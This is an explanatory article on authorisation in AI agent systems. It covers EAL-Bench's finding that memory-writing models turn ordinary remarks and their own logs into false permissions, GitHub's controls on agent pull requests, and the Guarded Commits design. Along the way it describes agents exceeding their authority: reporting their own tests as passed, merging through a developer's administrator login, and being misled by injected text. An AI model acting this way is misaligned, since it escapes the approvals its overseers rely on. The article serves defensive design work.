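AuthMem-Bench keeps each claim fixed and varies who made it, but real permissions also change over time. A manager may allow a purchase on Monday, lower the limit on Wednesday and withdraw the permission on Friday, and an agent that works from notes needs them to stay current. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, EAL-Bench, has no attacker, and the false permissions arise when a model updates its own notes.

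### A permission narrowed to lunches

In the paper's catering example, an approver allows catering purchases and later narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the wider permission. The record has no authority to grant permissions, but the model that keeps the notes replaces the narrower permission with the wider one. If somebody then asks for an evening reception, an agent that has only the notes will find a permission that seems to cover it and place the order.

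EAL-Bench divides this work between two models. The writer reads an organisation's messages and maintains a memory of the permissions in force. The executor receives that memory, a policy and a request, and can carry out the request, ask for authorisation or decline. A ledger that neither model can read determines what was allowed at each moment.

The 36 cases cover purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Each purchasing history has 65 to 84 messages, which the writer receives in five or six blocks. Requests come in pairs, one permitted and one not, that differ in a single detail such as the amount or the time. Seven models served as writers and two as executors.

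Memory contains *false authority* when it permits a requested action that the ledger doesn't. For unauthorised requests, let *F* mean that the memory contains false authority for the action, and *G* that the executor carries the action out. *P*(*F*) is then the rate at which false authority forms, and *P*(*G* | *F*) is the rate at which it propagates to action. Together they account for nearly all of the unauthorised actions:

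*P*(*G*) = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*G* | *F*) + *P*(not *F*) × *P*(*G* | not *F*)

The executor can take an unauthorised action because the memory wrongly permits it, or even though the memory doesn't permit it. In purchasing, structured memory updated step by step wrongly permitted 25.9% of unauthorised requests, and the executor carried out about 98% of those. Wrong permissions in memory therefore led the executor to carry out about 25.5% of all unauthorised requests. The measured total was 26.6%, so only about one percentage point came from the executor acting without a permission in memory.

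### Writing the memory once or updating it step by step

The researchers compared free text with structured memory, in which each permission is a record with fixed fields. They also varied how the writer produced the memory. The figures are simple averages over the three areas of work.

| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, written once from the whole history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
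| Structured, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured, rebuilt every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Free text, written once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |

A step-by-step writer receives its previous memory and the new block, but not the earlier messages. The missing messages don't seem to be the main problem, because the results didn't change when the researchers added the six most similar to the new block. The keyword search that selected them may have missed the message that mattered. But a model prompted to update a memory may also tend to treat anything new as a change, while a model that reads everything at once can compare a stray remark with the approver's decision.

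Rewriting memory can also hurt performance on tasks that don't involve permissions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on a stream of abstract puzzles when it repeatedly rewrote its own lessons, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its attempts.

In EAL-Bench, however, raw records are not a safe substitute. Executors that received the full message history carried out none of 72 unauthorised purchases, but they carried out 25 of 192 unauthorised financial orders and 43 of 128 unauthorised cybersecurity actions.

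To confirm that memory was the cause, Cerruti and colleagues took structured memories containing false authority and gave the executor the same request with the faulty memory and with a corrected one. It acted in 386 of 390 trials (99.0%) with the faulty memory and in 1 of 390 with the corrected one. Swapping one executor for the other changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than a percentage point in each area. A more obedient model would not have helped, because an executor that obeys every permission it can read will still act wrongly if the permission is false.

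The percentages depend heavily on the design of the cases. The histories deliberately include superseded permissions that later messages repeat, and the requests fall just inside or just outside a limit. A company whose staff seldom mention old limits would presumably have fewer errors. Real records could also be harder to follow than those in EAL-Bench, where only one kind of official can grant permission, the messages are complete and in order, and the changes are unusually explicit. The executor always receives the whole memory, so the benchmark leaves out cases where a search fails to find the right note. The 27.7% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular company, but the comparisons between methods are still informative because all the methods were tested on the same cases.

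### Remarks read as grants

In purchasing and finance, nearly all the failures began when the writer changed a permission to match a remark from someone with no authority to change it. Excluding the tests that used the agent's own log, this accounted for 815 of 819 failures in purchasing and 442 of 464 in finance. Three language models classified the cause of each failure, and all three agreed on 95% of the cases left to them.

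The remarks can be quite ordinary, as they were in one purchasing case. The permission in force covered computing and storage credits from one vendor, up to $9,500. The writer's record covered computing, storage and managed support, up to $18,000. It cited a note from the vendor-management team and two status lines reporting that a data migration had imported the original $18,000 figure into the company's business software. A status line can accurately report what a database contains without authorising anyone to spend the money. The executor placed two orders that the real permission didn't cover.

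The researchers then generated 108 purchasing histories, in groups of three, to isolate the effect. The histories in each group differed only in how often colleagues or system messages repeated the old permission after the approver had changed it.

| Later repetitions of the old permission | Unauthorised requests that the memory permitted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 13.4% |

The problem appeared after two repetitions and was no worse after four. The way the approver changed a permission may also matter. Memory wrongly permitted 18.5% of requests when the approver had amended a permission in place, compared with 6.4% when the approver had cancelled it and issued a new one. These histories also differed in dates, amounts and surrounding text, which weakens the comparison. Still, cancelling and reissuing takes an approver little effort and might be worth trying.

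### Valid updates that fail to save

The cybersecurity failures had a different cause. In 503 of 529, the writer tried to record a genuine change and the memory system rejected the update.

A typical failure began when the duty officer, who controls emergency permissions, revoked a permission for one production system and issued a new one for another. The writer planned the right update, but it first tried to delete a list entry that didn't exist, and its second attempt exceeded the memory's size limit. After two failed attempts, the software keeps the last version it accepted, so the old permission stayed active and the executor installed a patch on the system the officer had just excluded.

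Keeping the last good version is a normal way to protect data from a bad write. It fails closed for a new permission, since the agent can't yet use what it hasn't recorded, but it fails open for a revocation, since the agent can still act on the old permission. The software already logs every rejected update, so a developer could have the agent stop acting on a memory until the latest change has been saved. That would delay legitimate work whenever a save failed, but an operator would know the reason for the delay.

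More space also helped in cybersecurity, where doubling the size limit for four of the writers lowered the unauthorised rate from 12.5% to 1.6%. In purchasing, even a roughly fourteen-fold increase made little difference, because the writers seldom used the extra space and had usually misread a message rather than run out of room.

### The agent's own log as false evidence

A deployed agent usually logs its actions, and a memory writer may read that log along with everything else. Cerruti and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the history after each request, recording what the executor had done. The writer then updated the memory before the executor handled the next request. The researchers went through each case's requests three times. In a control version, the added line was a neutral notice with no information about actions.

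The writers created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log lines. In the control, only 4 records were based on the notices alone.

In one case, the executor correctly declined to place an unauthorised $5,700 order for a coffee service and referred it for approval. The log line recorded the referral, along with the buyer, vendor, category and amount. The writer turned this record of a request for approval into an active permission for exactly that order.

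Unauthorised actions were only 2.7 percentage points above the control, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.6, while legitimate work was 14.3 points below it. In cybersecurity, the final memories held an average of 4.4 genuine active permissions per run, compared with 5.8 in the control and 7.8 at the start. The researchers haven't traced which log lines caused the losses. The executor refused or referred requests most often in cybersecurity, so the writer may have treated some of these refusals as evidence that permissions had ended. In finance, the log made no clear difference.

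An agent needs some record of its actions, if only to avoid paying a bill twice. But that record can be kept separate from the material the model uses to work out permissions, and these results are a good reason to do so.

### What the remedies cost

The researchers tried several remedies on structured memory updated step by step. Each cell gives the percentage of unauthorised requests carried out, then the percentage of legitimate ones carried out. The last column counts every request equally, so it starts from 23.5% rather than the 27.7% average over the three areas.

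| Remedy | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Finance | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 / 96.2 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 45.9 / 98.8 | 23.5 / 93.1 |
| Source filter | 7.0 / 12.8 | 10.5 / 88.4 | 1.2 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 53.2 |
| Event log with fixed update rules | 9.2 / 92.1 | 11.6 / 77.5 | 4.9 / 24.4 | 9.3 / 68.6 |
| Written instruction | 8.5 / 98.5 | 20.4 / 78.7 | 11.8 / 99.4 | 15.0 / 89.1 |
| Rebuilding every three blocks | 5.6 / 96.6 | 6.6 / 92.7 | 0.7 / 98.8 | 4.9 / 95.2 |

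**The source filter** deletes a permission record unless everyone it cites has the power to grant permission. If the writer cites both the approver's decision and a colleague's message about it, the filter deletes the record, even when the permission is genuine. This is why only 12.8% of legitimate purchases went through. A looser filter that accepted any record with at least one authorised source would also accept a record that cited the approver's original message but took its amount from a colleague.

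With **the event log**, the writer reports only what has changed, such as a new grant or a revocation. Ordinary code adds the report to a permanent log and works out the current permissions by fixed rules. When the researchers supplied correct events, the code reproduced the ledger exactly, but the writers missed 2,959 events that changed someone's authority. A missed grant blocks legitimate work, and a missed revocation leaves an old permission active. The trade-off is quite good in purchasing, where unauthorised orders fell by about two-thirds and legitimate ones by four points. In finance, the log would stop three-quarters of legitimate orders. If the approver's own software recorded the events, no model would have to extract them from messages.

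**The written instruction** tells the writer, in one sentence, to record only what an authorised approver has granted, "no matter what anyone else says or asks". It adds almost no overhead and worked well in purchasing and finance, where misread remarks were the main problem. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled the unauthorised rate, because the writers produced more updates that the software rejected. Extra space removed the oversized updates but not the malformed ones, and nobody has explained why the instruction leads to malformed updates. A developer should find out which kind of error a system makes before adding it. The instruction also reduced the permission records created from the agent's log by 91%, although it didn't restore the lost legitimate work.

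In **rebuilding**, the writer discards its memory at every third block and writes a new one from the whole history so far. It was the only remedy that reduced unauthorised actions in all three areas without a noticeable loss of legitimate ones. The writer had to read 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text, and the amount grows with the history.

The benefit depends on when the rebuild happens. In the longer purchasing cases, the unauthorised rate was 2.5% with a rebuild at the last block. With a rebuild at the fourth block followed by two ordinary updates, it was 48.1%, no better than never rebuilding (38.0%). The last two blocks contained the misleading remarks, so the updates introduced errors into a memory that the rebuild had just corrected. The finance cases happened to end on a rebuild, which makes the 0.7% result look too favourable. A developer can't predict when a misleading remark will arrive,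 but could rebuild the memory just before any action with serious consequences.

Having the writer produce several versions and choose the best helped less. With eight versions per purchasing case, at least one was exactly right in 54.2% of cases, but the writer chose such a version in only 23.8%. A separate model reviewing the same versions did little better, at 25.0%. The unauthorised rate fell from 11.3% to 8.5%.

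### Why a correct source label can't show that a permission is still valid

Even after source filtering, the memory wrongly permitted 5.4% of unauthorised requests, nearly all in cybersecurity. The records behind these errors cited the right official, but most of the distinct errors the researchers examined involved permissions that the official had since revoked.

A source label records a past event, such as the duty officer granting a permission on a certain date. That record remains true after the officer revokes the permission. Because the label on the original message doesn't include later events, it can't show whether the permission still holds.

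Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this in five memory systems, including LangMem, the library that EAL-Bench uses. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, but the new one didn't. Both were genuine company policies, so both would pass a check of their source.

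When the change arrived as ordinary text, three of the systems, including LangMem, didn't mark the old policy as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Zep marked it in six but didn't pass the mark on to the application. Graphiti marked it in four. When the researchers set the mark themselves, Graphiti still returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials. Another product, mem0, hides marked records by default, but when that setting was changed, agents took the unsafe action in 42.1% of trials.

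Hiding records marked as superseded reduced unsafe actions to zero in 1,620 trials. Telling the models to disregard superseded policies only lowered the rate from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policies those were. The system therefore has to check whether a record is valid when reading it, while the mark is still available.

This check can miss saved decisions that were based on a revoked policy. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers took runs in which an agent had acted on the revoked policy and saved its decision as a new record. The filter hid the old policy but not the decision, which nobody had revoked. A second agent, working on a related task, then took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 22 of 358 as current records, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5%. A company that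 deliberately saves its agents' decisions is closer to the 71.6% case.

Keeping an accurate list of current permissions isn't enough either. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two histories. In one, an organisation lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes the permission to Agent 2. In the other, the organisation has also given Agent 2 permission directly. Both agents may export data in either history, so the note "Agents 1 and 2 may export data" is correct in both. Then the organisation revokes Agent 1's permission. Agent 2 loses access in the first history and keeps it in the second, but the agent can't tell from the note which history applies.

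The amount of hidden information grows quickly with the number of agents. If a permission passes from an organisation along a chain of *N* agents, *N*(*N* − 1)/2 extra grants could skip ahead in the chain. None of them would change who has access today, but any of them could affect who keeps it after a later revocation. An exact record therefore needs at least that many yes-or-no facts, which is 45 for ten agents. A database can store these easily, but a summary listing only who has access omits them all.

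Choi and colleagues also tested how well models maintain such records. They used pairs of histories that required opposite answers and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A Qwen model got 57 of 96 pairs right with notes it had written itself and 94 with an exact ledger. A Gemma model got 61 and 88. The exact ledgers fitted within the size limit for the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

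A separate test compared a system that carried out whatever the model proposed with one that first checked a trusted ledger. The Qwen model made eight unauthorised attempts in each system. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it. The model's judgement was equally poor in both systems, as it got no pair completely right. The test didn't cover a ledger that was itself out of date.

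## Agent-written pull requests and the check before merging

Members of software teams have long checked each other's changes before they take effect, much as the trusted ledger checked the Qwen model's proposals. They keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a shared *repository*. A repository can have several *branches*, which are parallel versions of the files that people can edit separately. One branch, often called `main`, is the official version. In many companies, a deployment program automatically copies whatever is added to `main` to the live servers.

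A developer who wants to change `main` makes the change on another branch and opens a *pull request*, a request to *merge* that branch into `main`. The pull request shows the *diff*, the lines added and removed, and lets reviewers comment and approve. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, administrators can make `main` a *protected branch* that accepts changes only through pull requests with enough approvals. The pull request is then a proposal, and merging it carries out the action.

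This is safer than the refund table. The deployment program reads only `main`, so it can't deploy an unapproved change by failing to check a column. Safety then depends on who can merge and what GitHub checks when they do.

### What GitHub's coding agent may do

Copilot cloud agent takes a coding task and returns a draft pull request. According to GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can give it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. It can push code to only one branch, either a new one for the task or the branch of a pull request where someone asked for its help.

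| Step | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Write code on the agent's branch | The agent, or a person with write access |
| Mark the agent's draft as ready for review | A person |
| Give an approval that counts | A person other than the one who requested the work |
| Run automated workflows on the agent's code | By default, only after a person with write access agrees |
| Merge | A person |

The third row applies where a repository requires approvals. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the requester's own approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. This rule covers a case that Clark and Wilson didn't address, in which a clerk asks a model for a refund and then approves it. GitHub treats the requester as a co-author of the code and lists them as one on each commit (a saved set of changes), with a link to the agent's session log. The provenance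 record therefore helps determine who may approve the code, but it doesn't count as an approval.

The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. There, the requester can read the draft alone and merge it.

Since September 2026, a model can also approve pull requests on GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviewing feature submit approvals that count toward the required number. The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if new commits arrive. The announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. If there is none, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that one model wrote and another approved, and a person would only have to press the merge button. Like Pontoon's pretranslation,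 the setting is a standing permission that an administrator gives before anyone has seen the particular change.

### When new commits cancel an approval

On GitHub, a person's approval doesn't always lapse when the code changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses stale approvals. With this setting on, GitHub records the diff at approval and cancels the approval if the diff later changes, which happens when new code is added to the branch and can happen when a related pull request is merged into `main`. Without this setting, an agent can add code to an approved pull request and the approval remains, much as row B stayed "approved" after its amount changed.

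A less strict setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. Earlier approvals still count, so a team that requires five doesn't have to collect them all again after a small correction, but only one reviewer may have read the final version. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team is worried about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request.

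Even an unchanged diff can have a different effect if `main` has changed in the meantime. Suppose one pull request renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. Each could pass its tests separately, but merging both would break the program. GitHub can require a branch to be up to date with `main` before merging. It also offers a *merge queue*, which tests each approved pull request against the latest version.

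GitHub also attaches rejections to commits. If two open pull requests point to the same commit and a reviewer has rejected one, nobody can merge the other until someone resolves the rejection. An agent therefore can't avoid a rejection by opening a second pull request for the same commit. It presumably could by saving the same change as a new commit, though the new pull request would still need its own approvals.

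Some of the defaults are permissive. Branch protection doesn't apply to administrators unless someone enables that setting. A required *status check*, such as a set of tests, counts as passed if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". Unless an administrator has specified which app a check's status must come from, any person or program with write access can set it, so an agent with that access could report that its own tests passed.

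### Workflows that run before the merge

An unmerged pull request can have effects outside its branch, because testing code means running it. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs scripts called *workflows* in response to events such as new code arriving in a repository. These scripts may have access to passwords and keys. If an agent's change made a test send the deployment key to an outside server, running the tests would leak the key, and rejecting the pull request afterwards wouldn't undo the leak.

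GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, workflows on Copilot's pull requests don't run until a person with write access has looked at the code and clicked "Approve and run workflows". The pull request still needs a separate approval before anyone can merge it. GitHub advises particular care when reviewing changes to workflow files.

Waiting for someone to approve the workflow run delays feedback on whether the code works. In March 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this wait (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Skipping approval seems reasonable for a repository whose workflows hold no secrets and can't change anything outside the test machine. In a repository where they can deploy software, it would give unreviewed code access to the deployment credentials.

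### Separating the agent from the job that writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a different system from Copilot cloud agent, runs agents inside GitHub Actions for tasks such as correcting documentation or adding tests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the system's designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. They therefore give the agent's job read-only access to the repository.

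If the agent wants to open a pull request, the system handles the request in stages:

1. The agent edits its own copy of the code and submits a request. A small program checks the request's format and adds it to a file.
2. When the agent has finished, a separate job examines the request and the code changes for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job uses a model too, but has no write permission.
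3. If the examination passes, fixed filters check that the request is of a permitted type and within the permitted number, and remove unwanted content such as certain links.
4. Another job, which has only the write permissions it needs, applies the changes to a new branch and opens the pull request.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, nothing reaches the repository if the examining job finds a threat or fails to finish. By default, that job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent might also mislead it. The fixed filters and limited permissions don't have this weakness. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that the agent never receive the write credentials and that requests reach the writing job only as stored files. Even if a hostile instruction makes the agent request something foolish, the agent can't carry out the request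 itself.

The writing job also enforces limits that the agent can't change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives the defaults as one pull request per run, opened as a draft, with at most 100 files. The job refuses changes to software dependency lists, workflow files and the instruction files that agents read. If the setting that controls these refusals has an unrecognised value, the job treats it as "blocked".

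No person approves a request before the writing job carries it out. This is fine for a draft pull request, which is only a proposal. But teams can also enable outputs in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* that approve a waiting workflow run, submit an approving review, or merge a pull request. The merge output is experimental and can't merge into a repository's default branch. If a team enables reviews without listing the permitted types, the agent may request an approving review. GitHub recommends allowing only comments.

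A team could therefore keep every write credential away from its agent and still treat the agent's request as an approval. Separate jobs prevent the agent from acting directly, but the team also has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

### Approval in one place and the credential in another

Neither of GitHub's systems gives its agent a credential that can merge code. But many developers run other agents on their own computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor restrict which files and networks an agent can reach, but typically run its commands where the developer's login credentials are available. The agent can then use those credentials to ask GitHub to merge an unapproved pull request as if it were the developer.

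A protected branch would normally block that merge. By default, however, the protection does not apply to administrators, so if the developer is one, it does not apply to an agent using the developer's login either. Other services may offer no such protection. For example, if a writing assistant has the password for a company's website, the website may publish whatever the assistant sends.

GitHub can tie a reviewer's approval to the diff, but doesn't tie it to a fixed copy of the test results the reviewer saw or to the version of the company's rules that applied. If something goes wrong, an investigator can find out that a reviewer approved the change but may not be able to work out why.

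### How a guarded commit works

*Guarded Commits*, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, deals with both problems. It puts the credential in a small program called the *adapter*, the only program able to merge. The adapter checks a stored approval record before it acts. Other programs prepare that record in four steps.

First, a *transaction manager* opens a record for the proposed merge and saves in it the version of the company's rules in force and how far the approval ledger extends. The *ledger* is append-only, so programs can add entries but not change or remove old ones.

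Next, a *validator* checks the work plan, which lists the possible steps and the routes between them. Every route to the merge must include the right kind of approval. For example, a documentation change might go from tests to any reviewer and then to the merge, while a change to payment code has to go through a member of the payments team.

The reviewer then receives a fixed set of evidence, such as the diff and the test results, and can approve, reject or edit the change. Finally, the system records the decision in the ledger, along with the reviewer's identity, the evidence, the version of the rules and a hash of the approved code.

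The hash binds the approval to the exact code. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find different code that has the same hash, so the adapter only has to hash the code it is about to merge and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. A match shows that the code is the same, but not who approved it. The design relies on the ledger service to record the approver correctly, whereas some payment systems use a signature made by the approver.

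The adapter merges the code only if four conditions hold:

1. **Path.** The work followed one of the validated routes and received the approval that this route requires. A record made by trusted software shows which steps ran, because the model isn't allowed to report its own route.
2. **Policy version.** The decision was made under the version of the rules, and the state of the ledger, that the transaction manager noted at the start.
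3. **Exact content.** The code has the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edited the code, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. **Reused decisions.** If the approval relies on an earlier decision or an automatic rule instead of a new review, that reliance has passed its own checks.

If any condition fails, the adapter refuses to merge. An agent that controls everything outside the trusted programs could prevent a merge, but it could not forge an approval or merge without one. This holds only if the agent cannot access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest several ways to arrange that, including a network that lets only the adapter contact the merging service, and a short-lived token that works for one action on code with a specific hash.

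The second condition may be weaker than it sounds, because it requires the same version of the rules throughout, not the latest one. If the shop decides at noon that payment code needs two reviewers, a merge that began at 11:00 under the old rules would apparently still pass at 12:30. The paper also doesn't explain how a reviewer withdraws an approval before the merge. Without a way to cancel open transactions, a shop using the design could repeat the failure in which Agno made a transfer that the person had already withdrawn.

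### One merge that passes and one that doesn't

Suppose the shop's coding agent proposes a fix to make the payment program pay only refunds marked as approved. The transaction manager records that the rules are at version 12 and the ledger has 940 entries. The tests pass, and Priya from the payments team reads the diff and approves it. The system adds entry 941 to the ledger, including the code's hash, which begins `7c1e`.

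Before merging, the adapter confirms that the work took the route for payment code and that Priya may approve such changes. It also confirms that her decision used version 12 of the rules and the ledger as it stood at the start, that the code still has the hash `7c1e`, and that nobody has reused an old decision. The adapter then merges the code, and the deployment program installs it. The adapter can't use entry 941 for this merge a second time.

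Suppose that after Priya's approval, the agent adds a commit to correct a spelling mistake in a comment. The same commit also changes the program to treat an empty decision column as approved. Priya's approval is still in the ledger, and the route and the rules haven't changed. But the code's hash now begins `b802`, so the adapter blocks the merge and requests a new review. Without this check, the shop would have installed a program that pays the £300 in row C.

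The adapter would also have refused if the agent had corrected only the spelling, because a hash can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. Priya would then have had to review the pull request again for a one-letter change. She could have avoided this by correcting the spelling herself during the first review, since the design lets her approve an edited version.

A merge can fail even after a valid approval. If the merging service fails after the system has recorded the approval, the adapter tries again with an identifier derived from the approval record, so that a correctly implemented service can recognise the repeated request. If the service acts but the ledger has no entry, the system blocks further actions on the same target or starts a new review.

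### Reusing an earlier approval

Reviewers sometimes see the same proposal twice, for example when a team closes a pull request and an agent later opens an identical one. The design can reuse the earlier decision if the rules are the same version, the new case matches the old one, and the original reviewer still has the right to approve it. A reviewer who has left the payments team would no longer have that right.

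Under this design, a pull request counts as a match only if the repository, rules, test results and diff are all the same after the system has standardised details such as line endings. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, sometimes let an action through because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

Each reuse of an approval also creates a new ledger entry with the current code's hash and a pointer to the original decision. That pointer has to lead to a decision by a person or a permitted automatic rule, because one reused approval can't justify another. If no earlier decision matches, the system prompts a person to decide.

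### Tests on synthetic plans and public records

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the validator on 999 synthetic plans. They took 333 arrangements of branching steps and inserted faults in which an approval step was missing, was the wrong kind, or covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is useful evidence that it works as intended, but the researchers wrote the plans and chose the faults themselves. The plans also contained no loops, so a system that can send work back for another review would first have to list each possible repetition as a separate step.

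The researchers then converted 271,035 public records into the form the design uses. These comprised 33,056 agent-written pull requests, 236,532 passages from Wikipedia's Content Translation tool and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. When the researchers reconstructed the 252,386 records that included the relevant content, each record's hash matched its original. Those records therefore contained enough to rebuild what the person had decided on, though not necessarily everything they had looked at.

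The researchers estimated how many reviews the design could have skipped. They replayed the records in order, letting the system reuse only earlier decisions, and compared each result with the person's decision. They then added automatic rules for pull requests and translations.

| | Pull requests | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews skipped by reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
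| Disagreement with people, all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement with people, all cases | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

Reusing earlier decisions on its own saved almost no work on pull requests, because few were identical. It skipped far more reviews of translations and writing suggestions, but the reused decision differed from the person's in roughly a third of the skipped translation reviews and 38% of the skipped writing reviews.

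The matching test probably explains part of this. For pull requests, it compares the proposed code. For translations, it compares the original sentence and the two languages but not the machine's draft, and for writing suggestions it compares the preceding text but not the suggestion. The system could therefore reuse the approval of one draft for a different draft of the same sentence. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the test compares everything relevant to the decision, or if another check covers the rest. They present the translation and writing results as stress tests and don't recommend either set-up.

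The public records also contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers couldn't check whether each reviewer was still authorised to approve. The reuse figures measure how often similar cases recur, and a system that also checked credentials would skip fewer reviews.

### The translation rule that skipped further reviews

The rule for translations skipped a review if a passage was short, came from a subject area classed as low-risk, and passed automatic checks of its glossary terms and structure. It skipped a further 8.21% of all reviews and added disagreements in 5.20% of all cases. Dividing one by the other gives the rule's own rate:

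5.20 / 8.21 ≈ 63%

The rule led the system to skip about 19,400 further reviews, and in about 12,300 of them the system accepted a draft that the translator had changed. Each ledger entry records why the system skipped a review, so the researchers could trace these disagreements to the rule. The overall disagreement rate of 10.6% alone would not have shown how badly the rule performed.

The researchers searched for patterns in all 25,004 disagreements among the skipped reviews, including those from reuse, but could label only 13.8%. In most of these, the translator had smoothed an awkward sentence or moved a phrase, and in 145 the translator had changed a specialised term. The rule's checks weren't designed to find such problems. The labels came from a keyword search and nobody verified them by hand, so they are best read as examples.

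A disagreement doesn't prove that the machine's draft was wrong, because one translator may reword a phrase that another would have kept. Some translators may also have changed good sentences only to get past Wikimedia's limits on unedited text, as Djido complained of having to do. The paper also doesn't give the share of all passages that translators edited. If that share was also about 63%, the rule was no better than picking passages at random.

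Even so, the result is a good reason not to use this rule. The rule was supposed to identify drafts that didn't need a person's attention, but people had changed most of the drafts it selected.

The rule for pull requests did much better. It skipped the review if a change affected only documentation files on an approved list and passed the automatic checks. Together with reuse, it skipped about 2,800 reviews, and only about 1% of those skips disagreed with the recorded decision. But documentation changes can still cause harm in a repository where agents work. GitHub Agentic Workflows blocks agents from changing `README.md` and similar files by default, because other agents often read them for context. A sentence added there could influence every later agent that reads it, so a team that skips reviews of documentation should leave those files off its list.

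None of these experiments involved a live deployment. No agent tried to bypass the adapter, no reviewer used the approval screen, and the researchers didn't test whether a company could keep the merge credential away from its agents. They propose running the design and GitHub's own controls on the same pull requests, then comparing how quickly each lets a team find the cause of a bad merge. GitHub can already cancel an approval when the code changes and apply its rules to administrators, so the comparison would mainly test whether the fixed evidence and recorded routes are worth the added complexity.

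## Payments that require approval of the exact amount and recipient

A guarded commit ties a reviewer's approval to the exact code. Similarly, European law has for years required approval of many payments to be tied to the exact amount and recipient, under a rule called *dynamic linking*. Newer designs for payments by agents add digital signatures, so a seller or an auditor can check an approval without relying on the bank's records.

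### Dynamic linking

The rule is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Before making a remote payment, a bank normally has to check the payer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The check produces an *authentication code*, which has to meet four conditions:

1. The payer knows the amount and the payee (the recipient).
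2. The code is specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

Suppose the shop opens a branch in Dublin, and a clerk there approves a €60 bank transfer to a customer, Mr Lee. The bank's app shows "€60.00 to Mr Lee" and the clerk confirms with a fingerprint, which produces a code for that payment. If the model then changes the refund to €600, as in row B, the code no longer matches and the bank has to refuse the transfer. The bank also has to refuse if the model substitutes another person's account or submits the €60 again with the same code. To approve €600, the clerk has to confirm again with the new amount on the screen.

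The required link covers only the amount and the payee, so the code could stay valid if the model changed the order number on the transfer. For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. If the clerk approves €40 for Ms Shah and €60 for Mr Lee together, somebody could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list. A careful bank would check each line, but Article 5 doesn't appear to require it.

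The rule is still in force, although the EU is replacing the 2015 directive that it supplements. A new regulation will cover strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the reform by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). On 2 November, the package still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication before any of it could become law.

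### What a digital signature adds

The regulation doesn't specify how a bank should link the code to the payment. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. But if the bank can compute it, the code is weak evidence in a dispute between the bank and the payer, and a merchant can't check it.

A *digital signature* solves this with two linked keys. The signer keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to sign, while anyone can use the *public key* to check the result. RSA, an older scheme, shows how this works with very small numbers. Suppose the clerk's private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The software reduces the approved payment to a hash, which in this example is just the number 4. To sign, it raises 4 to the power of the private key and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

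4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. A merchant who has the payment, the signature and the public key can reverse the calculation:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result matches the payment's hash, so whoever signed had the private key. If someone changes the payment and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes this infeasible as long as the scheme is sound.

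A valid signature shows which key was used to approve the content, which a hash alone does not. The person checking the signature can't use the public key to produce further approvals.

### A purchase the user approves directly

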